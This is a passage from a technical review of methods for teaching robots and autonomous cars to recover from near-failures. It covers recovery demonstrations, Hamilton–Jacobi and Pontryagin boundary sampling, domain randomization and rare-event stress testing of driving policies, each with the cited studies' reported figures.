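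Hu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on their own robot, training the same type of policy on either RaC data or complete demonstrations. RaC needed at most half as much human data to reach the same performance. They made this comparison on only one of their three physical tasks, shirt hanging, because collecting enough complete demonstrations for all three was too expensive. The twofold gain is much smaller than the headline ratio, but it is better evidence because the comparison was controlled.

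RaC differs from complete demonstrations in more than the number of recoveries, since it also gathers data in states the policy reached and adds the policy's own successes. HG-DAgger-style takeovers do both too, and they performed better than complete demonstrations but worse than RaC. RaC's advantage over these takeovers is therefore more likely to come from its two rules, one about recovery and the other about ending the run after a takeover. In the simulated task, ending the run after the takeover worked better than letting it continue, even without the recovery rule.

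Hu and colleagues also report that policies from later rounds recovered and succeeded more often, but this is a correlation. They counted recoveries only in successful runs, and the later policies had also been trained on more data of every kind, so some of the improvement may come from better first attempts. A researcher could measure the contribution of retries directly by scoring the same runs twice, once by their actual outcomes and once counting any run with a failed attempt as a failure.

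### Filming recoveries by hand

In *EgoRecovery* (July 2026), Ge, Zhou and colleagues proposed collecting most recoveries without a robot. A person sets up a failure, such as a disk lying across the groove it should fit into, and corrects it by hand while cameras on their head and wrists record. This yielded about 516 usable recoveries per operator hour, counting time spent on set-up, resets and discarded attempts. Controlling a robot remotely through similar staged failures yielded 49.

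Ge and colleagues transfer only part of a hand's movement to the robot, because a robot cannot simply copy a hand. They reduce each stretch of recovery to four numbers that describe how the size of the remaining correction changes over a short period, but not its direction. A separate output of the network estimates whether the robot needs to recover, and this estimate determines how much the four numbers influence the robot's actions. The robot learns the direction of the correction and how to handle contact from its own recordings.

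The method was tested on inserting a brush, sweeping a table, placing a disk and stacking cubes. Each policy had 80 trials from normal starts and 80 from staged failures. Every training set included 50 successful robot runs per task.

| Data added for each task | Success from normal starts | Success from failed starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 0% |
| 300 filmed recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
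| 50 robot recoveries, 300 filmed ordinary runs | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 filmed recoveries, mixed directly | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| The same data with EgoRecovery's method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Adding filmed recoveries to 50 robot recoveries raised the success rate on failed starts from 52.5% to 85%, but filmed recoveries were almost useless without robot recoveries. At the measured rates, 300 filmed recoveries take about 35 minutes to collect. Spending roughly the same time on 30 more robot recoveries raised the success rate only to 60%. Replacing too many robot recoveries with filmed ones also lowered the success rate, which was 75% with 20 robot and 600 filmed recoveries.

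Ordinary films account for part of the gain. They contained no staged failures but raised success from failed starts to 65%. Directly mixing in filmed recoveries added only five more successes in 80, which could be chance. The advantage of filming recoveries instead of ordinary work therefore depends heavily on the training method. The gap between EgoRecovery and the direct mixture is 11 successes in 80, but Ge and colleagues trained each policy only once, so another training run might change its size.

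Companies already collect ordinary films in bulk. The newsletter Understanding AI described a start-up, Shift, that offered free cleaning in New York while its cleaners wore cameras, aiming to sell the recordings to robotics companies. Such films could cheaply add to a robot's general experience, but in Ge and colleagues' tests they helped recovery less than films of staged failures did, even in larger numbers. With 800 ordinary runs, the robot succeeded from failed starts 69% of the time, compared with 90% with 800 recoveries and EgoRecovery's method.

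### Staged failures or the policy's own

Hu and colleagues object to staged failures because different policies make different mistakes. People asked to invent failures may choose the obvious ones, such as a dropped cube, and overlook subtler ones, such as a gripper that repeatedly closes a centimetre too soon. Hu and colleagues doubt that recoveries collected entirely without running the policy would work well. Their experiments do not test this, because none of the training sets they compared consisted of staged failures.

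EgoRecovery shows that staged recoveries can teach a policy to handle other failures of the same type. The test positions differed from the training positions, but Ge and colleagues staged both, so the 85% does not measure recovery from the policy's own mistakes. The success rate from normal starts is more relevant to the dispute, because any failure there is the policy's own. It rose from 56% with robot recoveries alone to 80% with EgoRecovery, but these figures do not show how many runs included a recovery.

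The theory of noise injection is another reason to think that collecting data does not always require running the policy. In a smooth system, noise added to the expert's commands can replace the small errors a policy would make. The theory does not cover cases such as a burger sliding off a spatula, where contact has changed the scene and the robot needs a different plan.

IntervenGen's results favour collecting recoveries from the policy's own failures rather than staged ones, since new mistakes by the policy were more useful than replays of old ones. But the new mistakes were also more varied, and equally varied staged failures might have worked as well. To settle the question, a researcher would collect equal numbers of recoveries of each kind, use the same operators and training method, and test both policies from states in which other runs had actually failed.

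Until someone does this, operator time and risk to the hardware are a reasonable basis for choosing between waiting for failures and staging them. If a policy fails in half of its one-minute runs, an operator who waits for 50 failures needs about 100 minutes. If it fails in one run in 20, the operator needs nearly 17 hours, while staging 50 failures on the robot takes about one hour at Ge and colleagues' rate. Staging also spares the hardware some uncontrolled failures. However, a developer can stage only failures that someone has thought of or already seen, so the policy still has to run under supervision to reveal the others.

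## Locating the limit of recoverable states and training there

A developer who has equations or a simulator for a system can compute where failure becomes unavoidable without waiting for a policy to get there. The developer can then collect training data from states near that limit, or train a policy there with reinforcement learning.

### A function that is zero at the boundary

The calculation starts from a function ℓ(x) that gives the safety margin in state x. It is positive while the system is safe and zero or negative once it has failed. For a car approaching an obstacle, ℓ can be the remaining distance. A positive margin does not mean that the car can still stop, so control engineers define a second function:

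V(x) = max over all permitted controls of ( min over time of ℓ(xₜ) )

V(x) is the smallest margin reached from x onwards under the best possible controls. It is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. The car in the opening section travels at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so V is its distance to the obstacle minus its stopping distance of 56.25 metres. V is 3.75 metres when the obstacle is 60 metres away and −6.25 metres when it is 50 metres away.

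In practice the calculation covers only a fixed time horizon, which has to be long enough to include any failure. From 50 metres, a car under full braking hits the obstacle after 2.5 seconds. With a horizon of one second, the calculation ends while the car still has 24 metres left, so V is 24 and the state looks safe.

The standard way to calculate V is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from failure. On a grid of states with discrete time steps, a program first sets V equal to ℓ and then repeatedly applies the rule

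V(x) ← min( ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) )

where x′ is the state that follows x under action u. Each pass over the grid extends the horizon by one step. A few hundred grid points would be enough for the earlier one-variable system with its boundary at 1.5. But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. A realistic model of a racing car has eight, including its sideslip, yaw rate and wheel angle. With 100 values for each, the grid has 10¹⁶ points and takes up about 40 million gigabytes at four bytes per point.

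A method called DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that outputs V for any state and time. Training penalises the network wherever its output violates the continuous version of the rule above, so the sampled states need no labels. However, DeepReach normally samples states uniformly, and few of them land near the boundary, where accuracy matters most.

### Working backwards from a near miss

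In April 2026, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, proposed a way to generate states on the boundary directly. A car that only just stays on the road touches the edge at a moment when it is moving parallel to it. If it were still moving outwards, it would cross the edge, because it cannot change direction instantly. This gives the last point of a near miss, and the program reconstructs the rest:

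1. Draw random states inside the safety limit.
2. From each one, search by gradient descent for a point where the margin is zero and the system is moving parallel to the limit.
3. From that point, run the equations of motion backwards in time. At each instant, apply the permitted control that does most to increase the final margin.

Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control, identifies the control in the third step. Alongside the state, the program tracks a vector p, which measures how much a small change in each state variable would change the final margin. At the touching point, p is the gradient of the margin. Its value at earlier times follows from

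dp/dt = −(∂F/∂x)ᵀ p

where F(x, u) is the rate of change of the state. The right control is the one that maximises p · F(x, u).

For the braking car, the near miss ends with the bumper touching the obstacle at zero speed. The principle gives full braking throughout, so τ seconds before contact the speed is 8τ and the distance is 4τ². At τ = 3.75 the car is 56.25 metres away and moving at 30 metres per second, the same boundary point as before, which the program found without a grid. Full braking is the obvious best control here, but the best control in a fast bend is not obvious because braking and steering compete for the same grip.

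The method assumes smooth motion. A system that can stop instantly could move straight toward a limit and stop there, so its near misses need not end parallel to the limit. Dallas and colleagues suggest that uniform sampling around the limit may work well for such simple systems.

They tested the method on the eight-variable car model and an oval track, with 3 metres of road on either side of the centreline. Each network got 40% of its training samples from the interior of the safe region. The other 60% came either from boundary sampling by Pontryagin's principle or from uniform boundary sampling, with random sideways shifts of up to 10 centimetres. They trained four networks for each setting and compared the average failure rates.

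| Hidden layers | Training epochs | Uniform sampling | Pontryagin sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 30,000 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Three | 30,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Three, 4.5-second horizon | 70,000 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Three, 6-second horizon | 70,000 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The gap narrowed with longer training, which lowered the failure rate to 0.08. Better samples therefore mainly saved computation and data, although they still helped after 70,000 epochs when the network had to look further ahead. Both groups included boundary samples, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing them and does not measure the value of edge data over ordinary data.

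Dallas and colleagues also measured how well each network's safe set overlapped with a reference set, dividing the region the two sets share by the total region they cover. The reference set comes from a network trained with DeepReach for 300,000 epochs, because nobody can compute the exact set for this car. For the smaller network at 30,000 epochs, the overlap was 0.70 with Pontryagin sampling and 0.40 with uniform sampling. For the larger one at 70,000 epochs, it was 0.75 with Pontryagin sampling and 0.72 with uniform sampling. In the example they plot, uniform sampling made the safe set too large, which is dangerous because unsafe states are then treated as safe.

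### The filter corrects a driver but does not drive

The network in these experiments is not a driving policy. It estimates V for a safety filter, a program that corrects another controller's commands. At every moment, the filter looks for the command closest to the original one that satisfies

dV/dt ≥ −γV

where γ is a constant. (Dallas and colleagues use a version of V that includes a discount over time.) Far from the boundary V is large, so the driver may use up the margin quickly and the filter usually leaves the command alone. Close to the boundary, the margin may hardly shrink at all.

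A person raced a real car around the oval on a closed course while the filter corrected the steering and the motor torque. The car stayed on the track. The filter cut the torque by more than 1,200 newton metres as the car entered the turns, and the speed fell from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second. When the driver steered too little in one turn, the filter added the missing steering. A later simulation suggests that the driver's own commands would have taken the car off the track, but it used the same vehicle model that was used to train the filter. Dallas and colleagues do not report testing a uniformly trained filter on the real car, so the evidence for the advantage of Pontryagin sampling comes only from simulations.

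If a learned policy replaced the driver, the filter would prevent some of its crashes but would not teach it to recover. A developer could train the policy by using the backward paths as demonstrations, since they pair every state with a control, though Dallas and colleagues did not try this. The paths contain only the strongest useful response, so the developer would also need ordinary driving data.

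### Estimating the boundary from recorded failures

A developer who has no equations for the system can train a safety critic, a network that predicts from data whether a policy will fail from a given state. But a weak policy fails in many states from which a better one would recover, so its critic can label recoverable states as unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare this to a novice who drives off several narrow roads, decides that narrow roads are too dangerous and never gets the practice that would correct this belief. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate has the same bias.

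To fix this, they train a separate recovery policy whose only goal is to avoid failure, and use the critic to evaluate that policy. Suppose the system has no randomness and every unrecoverable state leads to failure within H steps. If a failure carries a penalty of 1, discounted by a factor γ for each step before it happens, the best recovery policy has an expected penalty of 0 in every recoverable state and at least γ^(H−1) in every unrecoverable one. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, that minimum is about 0.39, so a threshold between 0 and 0.39 separates the two kinds of state exactly. A critic trained on limited data will separate them less cleanly, and its training data must include failures as well as safe runs.

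### Starting practice inside the recoverable set

In reinforcement learning, the developer can choose the state in which each practice run begins. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, used this choice to train a controller for a simulated chemical reactor. A control-invariant set is a set of states in which the controller always has a permitted action that keeps the system inside the set. The reactor has only two state variables, reactant concentration and temperature, so they could compute the largest such set within the safety limits. No coolant temperature setting can stop a reactor outside this set from eventually violating a limit.

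Every practice run started from a random state anywhere in the set, not just at its edge. The reward depended on staying inside, and an action that left the set sent the reactor back to its previous state for another attempt. These resets gave the policy repeated practice at the edge, because the previous state was the last one from which the reactor could still have been saved.

After 10,000 practice runs, the resulting policies left the set in 8.42% of test runs on average, compared with 34.30% for policies trained without the set. After 50,000 runs, the rates were 4.84% and 14.58%. Individual policies ranged from 0.02% to 13.90% after 10,000 runs. Because the reward and the resets also differed, the starting states alone may not explain the improvement.

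Bo and colleagues provide more direct evidence on training at the boundary. They ran one policy under a supervisor program that predicted the next state before each action. Whenever the action would have taken the system out of the set, the policy trained further at that state. After 10,000 supervised runs, its failure rate on the test states had dropped from 7.91% to 0.02%. They did not give a second policy the same amount of extra training elsewhere in the set, so the choice of states may account for only part of the drop.

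### Starting states that change with the policy

The states that most need practice depend on what a policy can already do. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, start practice runs from states that an expert visited and favour those from which the current policy's runs end early. If a run lasts L steps out of a possible H, its starting state gets the weight

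max( (H − L)/H, δ )

where the small constant δ ensures that no state drops out completely. With H = 500, a start whose run ends after 50 steps gets a weight of 0.9, and one whose run lasts 450 steps gets 0.1. The program also moves the weights of similar states towards the new value, so it does not have to try every state separately.

One test of the method used a simulated maze where the only route to the goal crosses a narrow bridge between lava pits. The method needed about 150 expert states, roughly one demonstration, and learned faster than competing methods that had up to 15 times as much expert data. Learning was much slower when the starting states were chosen uniformly from the expert's states or when states near the goal were favoured.

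Mehra and colleagues also tried a fixed set of weights. They took random actions for four steps from each expert state and gave more weight to the states where those actions soon ended the run. Training was even faster at first, because an untrained policy acts much like a random one, so the weights suited it from the start. Later, the policy succeeded less often from unfamiliar starting positions. They attribute this to the weights staying the same while the critical states changed with the policy. For example, once a policy can cross the bridge reliably, more starts on the bridge take practice time away from places where it still fails.

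The experiment used 25 random seeds but only one maze, with four state variables. Run length is also only a rough measure of danger. If runs also end at the goal, a start just before the goal gets the same high weight as one beside the lava.

### Widening the range of conditions

A similar method works for conditions such as friction and load. In domain randomization, developers train a policy in a simulator whose physical parameters vary at random from run to run, within ranges they usually set by hand. *Automatic* domain randomization, which the AI company OpenAI introduced in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), adjusts the ranges during training:

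1. Start with a single value for each parameter, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. Pick one parameter and fix it at the lower or upper end of its range. Draw all the others at random from theirs.
3. Run the current policy and record how many times it succeeds.
4. After enough runs at that end, average the results. Move the end outwards if the average reaches an upper threshold, and inwards if it falls to a lower one.
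5. Between these tests, train on runs in which every parameter comes from its current range.

OpenAI's example is the size of the cube. Training begins with one size, and the range grows as the policy improves. The tests in step 2 cover edges but rarely corners, where all the parameters are near their limits at once. With ten parameters, one of them at its limit, the chance that the other nine all fall in the outermost tenth of their ranges, each on a chosen side, is one in a billion.

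The policy also needs memory, because the right action depends on conditions it cannot observe directly. A light block and a heavy one can look the same but respond differently to a push. OpenAI's researchers hypothesised that a policy trained on enough different conditions learns to infer the current ones during the run and adapt to them.

They tested this on a simpler task in which the hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 times. A policy trained with manually set ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. One trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. A longer and larger training run, which reached wider ranges, raised the average on the real hand to 32.0. Each policy had only ten trials on the real hand, and the last one also used more computation, so wider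 ranges may not explain all of its improvement. But the first two used the same training settings apart from the ranges, and the one with automatic ranges averaged almost five times as many successes on the real hand.

In simulation, the policy trained on gradually widening ranges learned fastest. Policies trained from scratch on fixed ranges taken from the automatic runs took longer, and the wider the ranges, the longer they took. The researchers suspect that under sufficiently hard conditions, a new policy would succeed too rarely to learn anything.

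Robotics researchers still use the technique. *ADEPT* (2026), a method for training dexterous robots, widens the ranges of joint stiffness, damping and friction when the success rate passes a threshold. However, Gao and colleagues warn that wide ranges alone are not enough.

### Expanding only as far as the policy can recover

Automatic domain randomization can narrow a range that proves too hard, but the policy keeps whatever it learned from the failed runs. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, added a way to undo this damage in a method for training four-legged robots. They divide the physical conditions into seven groups, including motor strength, body mass, outside pushes and the position of the centre of mass, and expand one group at a time. After a period of training on a wider range, the policy has to pass two checks:

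- In the new conditions, its runs must last at least 85% of the full length and follow the commanded movement closely enough.
- In the conditions it had already mastered, its tracking error may rise by at most 5% and its reward may fall by at most 5%.

If the policy passes, the program saves it and continues. If not, the program restores the last saved policy and later tries a smaller expansion, 40% of the way from the mastered limit to the failed one. For example, a policy that can handle twice the normal body mass but fails at three times that mass would next train with up to 2.4 times.

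Across 1,509 training periods, the range of mastered conditions went on to grow in 86% of cases where a policy had passed both checks. It grew in only 56% of cases where runs were long enough but performance in the old conditions had dropped, failing the second check, so staying upright was not enough to show that a policy was learning from the harder conditions.

Policies trained on the full target ranges from the start collapsed into short, unreliable runs, as did policies without the restoring step. Training on more kinds of variation did not always help. When Bai and colleagues shifted all seven groups beyond realistic levels at once, policies trained on only four groups succeeded in 36.8% of runs, compared with 28.1% for policies trained on all seven. Policies trained on all seven did better when only friction, inertia or the starting position changed. Bai and colleagues attribute the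 lower success rate to the extra groups, which they say used up training time and left fewer recoverable runs with difficult combinations.

They also compared their method with Active Domain Randomization, which succeeded in 14.7% of these runs. They label it ADR, but it is a different technique from OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, so the result is not evidence against OpenAI's method. They then tested the HORIZON policy on a real robot, without further training, with locked knees, 15-centimetre leg extensions and loads of 3 to 5 kilograms. A policy trained on a narrow range of conditions could not walk forward on the extended legs and barely kept its balance with the smaller load.

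Bai and colleagues call a condition recoverable if the current policy can still learn from it, which differs from the definition used here. The limits they find apply to a policy at one stage of training, and the policy may later handle a range that it fails now. In one run, for example, the range of motor variation failed the checks early but later expanded much further. Neither HORIZON nor OpenAI's method can therefore prove that no policy could handle a condition.

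### When the model puts the boundary in the wrong place

All these methods except the critic trained on recorded failures need a model of the system or a simulator. The method of Dallas and colleagues needs equations that a program can differentiate and run backwards. The method of Mehra and colleagues needs to start the system in any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but can be impossible with a physical machine, such as a car that would have to start mid-skid with a particular speed and rotation.

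A small error in the model also moves the boundary. Suppose the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared in the model, but its worn tyres allow only 7. The stopping distance from 30 metres per second is then 64 metres instead of 56. A start at 60 metres looks like a valuable near-failure state in the simulator but is unrecoverable on the road.

Bo and colleagues measured a similar error by adding random disturbances to their simulated reactor. When the supervisor relied on a model without disturbances, the reactor left the safe set in 28 of 10,000 runs, although the model predicted it would stay inside. When the supervisor checked each action against the worst disturbance it allowed for, there were no such failures. The check took 0.2 seconds, which is fast enough for a reactor that needs a new command every six seconds but too slow for a car at the limit of its grip. The check also works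 only if the real disturbances stay within the assumed bounds.

Real machines can also change after training. When OpenAI's researchers reran an unchanged policy that had averaged 18.8 successes on the robot hand in an earlier study, it averaged 4.0. They attributed the drop to later changes in the hardware and the simulation.

According to *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), wide randomization ranges produce policies that are robust but inefficient on the real system. Allowing for a wide range of errors can also leave recoverable states out of the training data. If a developer knows only that the car brakes at between 7 and 8 metres per second squared and plans for the worst case, the boundary lies at 64 metres. The dataset then contains no recoveries from between 56 and 64 metres, where a car with good tyres could still stop.

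## Finding rare failures in simulators and driving records

Nobody can compute the recoverable set for a car in city traffic, because it depends on what every nearby driver, cyclist and pedestrian does next. Developers instead have to search for dangerous situations in a simulator or in recordings from cars on the road. The search takes longer as the policy improves, because failures become rarer.

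### How many runs a rare failure takes

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, and a developer estimates p by counting the failures in n independent runs. If failures are rare, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is about

1/√(np)

Here np is the expected number of failures, so the precision depends on how many failures the developer sees. One hundred failures give a standard error of 10%. At a failure rate of one in a million, observing 100 failures takes 100 million runs, or about 190 years of driving at one minute per run.

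In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated a car in ordinary highway traffic. It crashed about once in 6.3 million runs of 400 metres each. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% by plain sampling took 190 million runs, or 76 million kilometres. A safer car needs even more runs, since halving the crash rate doubles the number needed to estimate it to within the same percentage.

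### Why rarity also hinders training

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that rare events are hard to learn from as well as hard to count. A training program calculates a gradient for each example, which gives the direction and amount by which to change the network's parameters, and averages the gradients over a batch of examples. If one example in a million contains a dangerous situation, 99.9% of batches of a thousand contain none.

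Suppose, for example, that increasing one parameter makes the policy safer. Each dangerous example gives a gradient of +1, and each ordinary example gives +1 or −1 at random. The ordinary gradients average out to zero, but only over a huge number of examples. With one dangerous example in a million, the true average gradient is 0.000001, and estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes 10¹⁴ examples. If the program sets all the ordinary gradients to zero, it needs only 10⁸ examples.

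Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and the gradients are about equally large for ordinary and dangerous examples, ignoring the ordinary ones reduces the variance of the estimate by at least a factor of 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of dangerous examples. They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, where one in a million is 6.

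Discarding ordinary examples removes noise but does not create dangerous ones. In the simple case, the developer still has to go through 100 million examples to find 100 that matter. The assumption that ordinary examples contribute nothing suits Liu and Feng's task of training simulated cars to provoke crashes, because those cars learn nothing from an empty road. It suits training a driving policy less well, because the policy also has to learn to follow its lane and route, which it learns from ordinary recordings.

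An earlier version of the article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), adds that crashes alone are not enough to train a driving policy. The data also needs near misses, so that training can compare actions that avoided a crash with actions that did not. Much of a crash recording may also be uninformative, because the danger began only when another vehicle maneuvered.

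### Searching for the most probable failure

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning program controls the environment and tries to make the tested system fail. At each time step t it chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. A probability model p(xₜ | sₜ) gives the likelihood of that disturbance in state sₜ. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the sequence that maximises

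p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

among all sequences that end in failure. They turn this into a reward with three parts:

- At every step before the end, the program receives log p(xₜ | sₜ). Adding up logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.
- If the run ends in a failure, the program receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, the program loses d, the distance by which the system missed failure. A miss by two metres therefore scores better than a miss by ten, which guides the search before it has found any failure.

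Maximising probability keeps the search from returning far-fetched failures. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who sprints into the road, which happens once in 10,000 runs. The car also crashes when a sensor error, a late signal and a sudden stop by the car in front coincide, which an engineer testing one disturbance at a time would never see. If each of these three events has an independent probability of one in 20, they coincide once in 8,000 runs, so the search returns this crash instead of the one with the pedestrian.

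The program does not need access to the simulator's internals, because it can choose the seeds of the random number generator and replay any failure by reusing them. Lee and colleagues used this kind of tree search to look for near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and reported their findings to its developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more probable.

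Knowing the most probable failure sequence is not enough to estimate how often the system fails, because a thousand slightly different sequences, each half as probable, could together cause 500 times as many crashes as that one.

### Drawing failures often and weighting them down

Importance sampling estimates the total failure rate by making dangerous events common in the simulator and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. If F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n runs drawn from q is

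P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is the importance weight. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one run out of 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of those runs but never otherwise. Its failure rate is then one in a million. If the developer makes the simulator stage these cut-ins in half of all runs, each run with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Then 20,000 runs contain about 100 crashes, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, again one in a million. The standard error is still 10%, but the developer needs 5,000 times fewer runs.

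The correction works only if q gives some probability to every failure that can happen under p. If the altered simulator never includes pedestrians, the estimate leaves out all crashes with pedestrians without any warning.

Long runs are also difficult because the weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios at all its steps, so small variations multiply. If the steps are independent and the mean square of the ratio is 1.1 at each step, the mean square of the product after 100 steps is about 13,800. A few runs with very large weights then dominate the estimate. According to Liu and Feng, this is why many existing methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

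The developer also has to decide what counts as failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a continuous measure, the shortest time to collision during a run, and estimates the probability that it falls below a threshold. This includes near misses, which are more common than crashes. But time to collision does not show whether a car can still stop. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 15 metres from a stationary obstacle, is 1.5 seconds from impact, and so is a car travelling at 30 metres per second, 45 metres away. If braking slows both at 8 metres per second squared, the slower car needs about 6 metres to stop and the faster one about 56 metres. With no room to swerve, only the slower car is inside the recoverable set.

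### Training the traffic on the moments that matter

Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole drives by changing the traffic as little as possible. The surrounding cars behave like recorded human drivers most of the time, so the probability ratio is exactly 1 at most steps. A neural network sets only the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes an adversarial move, such as a sudden lane change, at a given moment.

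The events needed to train this network are also rare, so Feng and colleagues developed dense reinforcement learning, which discards every state in which the controlled cars' actions don't affect the expected outcome. In practice, they keep the states in which a crash is possible within about a second, according to their model. The program then links the remaining states, so the reward for a crash passes directly from one critical state to the previous one. In one example, a car cuts in and forces the tested car to brake. Nothing important happens for 2.8 seconds, and then a second car changes lanes and causes a crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have to pass the reward back through the 28 irrelevant steps in between.

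To test the idea, they trained a network to cause crashes by controlling the eight cars nearest to the tested one. The dense method discarded 99.3% of all steps and learned to raise the crash rate, while the same algorithm trained on all the steps made no progress.

They then used dense learning to build a complete test environment. It needed an average of 91,000 runs to estimate the crash rate from the highway simulation to within 30%, about 2,100 times fewer than plain sampling. The reduction was about 2,400-fold at a simulated roundabout and 940-fold on highway drives of 25 kilometres. Crashes became about 20,000 times more frequent in the 400-metre runs, but the reduction in runs was only about a tenth as large because the crashes had unequal weights, which make an estimate less precise.

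When a real car drove among virtual ones on two physical test tracks, 156 tests were enough on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million under plain sampling. The largest reported speed-up, on the order of 100,000 times, comes from these tests, but Feng and colleagues had simplified the traffic model to keep the experiment manageable.

All these figures measure the speed of testing a car, not of training one. They exclude the computation used to train the traffic, which ran on 500 processor cores. Without further training, however, the same traffic could test a second car model about 1,000 times faster than plain sampling. Feng and colleagues suggest that the near misses it generates could also speed up the training of driving policies, but they left this for future work.

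They call the estimate unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with the simulation of ordinary traffic. If that simulation makes sharp cut-ins ten times too rare, importance sampling reproduces the error. This is a serious weakness, because the probabilities of rare behaviour are the hardest to learn from traffic data.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A program rewarded for every crash may stage crashes from which a policy can learn nothing. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second and the swerve begins when they are 25 metres apart, they collide half a second later, but the tested car would need a full second to move two metres sideways at 4 metres per second squared. Feng and colleagues show a crash in which three cars close in around the tested car together,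 which may also be impossible to avoid.

Searching for probable failures reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a probable crash can still be unavoidable. To check, a developer can start an expert from earlier and earlier states in the recorded run until it avoids the crash. That state is a useful near-failure example, and the policy can learn to copy the expert's actions from there. If the expert fails from every state after the danger became visible, the developer should not train the policy to imitate the expert's failed attempts as rescues.

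Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version of adaptive stress testing, which runs two systems in parallel and looks for cases where one fails and the other does not. They used it to find weaknesses of ACAS X relative to the older collision avoidance system. The method could also select training data, because the second system's success is evidence that the failure was avoidable, but it would miss avoidable failures that both systems share.

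### Retraining and searching again

Once a search has found avoidable failures, the developer can add them to the training data, retrain the policy and search again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), a survey, describes a study in which a program found adversarial scenes by varying the behaviour of pedestrians and other vehicles. Adding these scenes to the training data made an imitation-learned policy safer. *DeFIX* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to repair the failures of an imitation-learned policy.

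Searches usually find new failures after each round of retraining, partly because some were there all along. Suppose a policy has three kinds of failure, with probabilities of 5, 3 and 1 in a million. A search for the most probable failure may keep returning the first kind until retraining removes it, and only then find the second. Removing the first kind eliminates more than half of all failures, even though the next search still finds one.

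Retraining can also create failures, because the same network parameters determine the policy's actions in every situation. A policy that has learned to brake earlier when another car cuts in gives the car behind less warning. The situations the policy most needs to practice therefore change as the policy changes, as they do when choosing starting states in reinforcement learning.

The search can also miss some kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues found that their test environment underestimated the crash rate when they trained it only on traffic generated by its own latest version. If that version never tried a certain dangerous move, the training data contained no evidence that the move mattered. They avoided this by collecting all the training data with a fixed rule, which gave the most dangerous car a 1% probability of acting adversarially at each moment.

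Repairing more failures may not make the policy safer, so a developer needs to keep the earlier failures as a permanent test set and estimate the total failure rate again after each round. The old adversarial scenes are not enough for that estimate because the developer selected them for their effect on an earlier policy.

### Simulated variants of a real failure

A failure on a physical robot is certain to be realistic, but one example is rarely enough to retrain a large network. Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025), in *Fail2Progress*, use such a failure as a template for many simulated ones. Their robot plans with a skill effect model, a network that predicts how an action such as a push will change the relations between objects, for example whether a cup will still be inside a box. The method takes these steps:

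1. After each action, compare the observed relations with the predicted ones. A mismatch counts as a failure.
2. Rebuild the scene in a simulator and repeat the action there.
3. If the simulated outcome matches the real one, blame the model's prediction. If not, blame the simulator and do not use it to learn from this failure.
4. Generate many simulated scenes with the same relations between objects as in the real scene just before the failure.
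5. In these scenes, choose versions of the failed action whose outcome the model is least sure of, simulate them and retrain the model on the results.

The third step matters because a robot trained in a simulator where the cup stays in the box would learn to repeat its mistake. The fifth step focuses effort where an answer is most informative. The program measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0.69 if the model gives the cup a 50% chance of falling and 0.06 if it gives a 99% chance.

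The program generates the scenes by rearranging the observed objects, without creating new shapes. It adjusts a group of candidate scenes together using Stein variational inference, which moves them towards plausible arrangements while keeping them different from one another. The simulations can be crude because the model has to predict only relations, not exact positions.

Huang, Alvina and colleagues report that the method outperformed several alternatives in simulated and physical tasks such as organising a shelf and carrying several objects. The robot learns to predict the effects of its actions more accurately, which lets it plan around the failure. It does not learn a continuous steering or balancing response, so the results provide little evidence about recovery from a skid or a stumble. The method also assumes that the robot is undamaged and that nobody else disturbs the scene.

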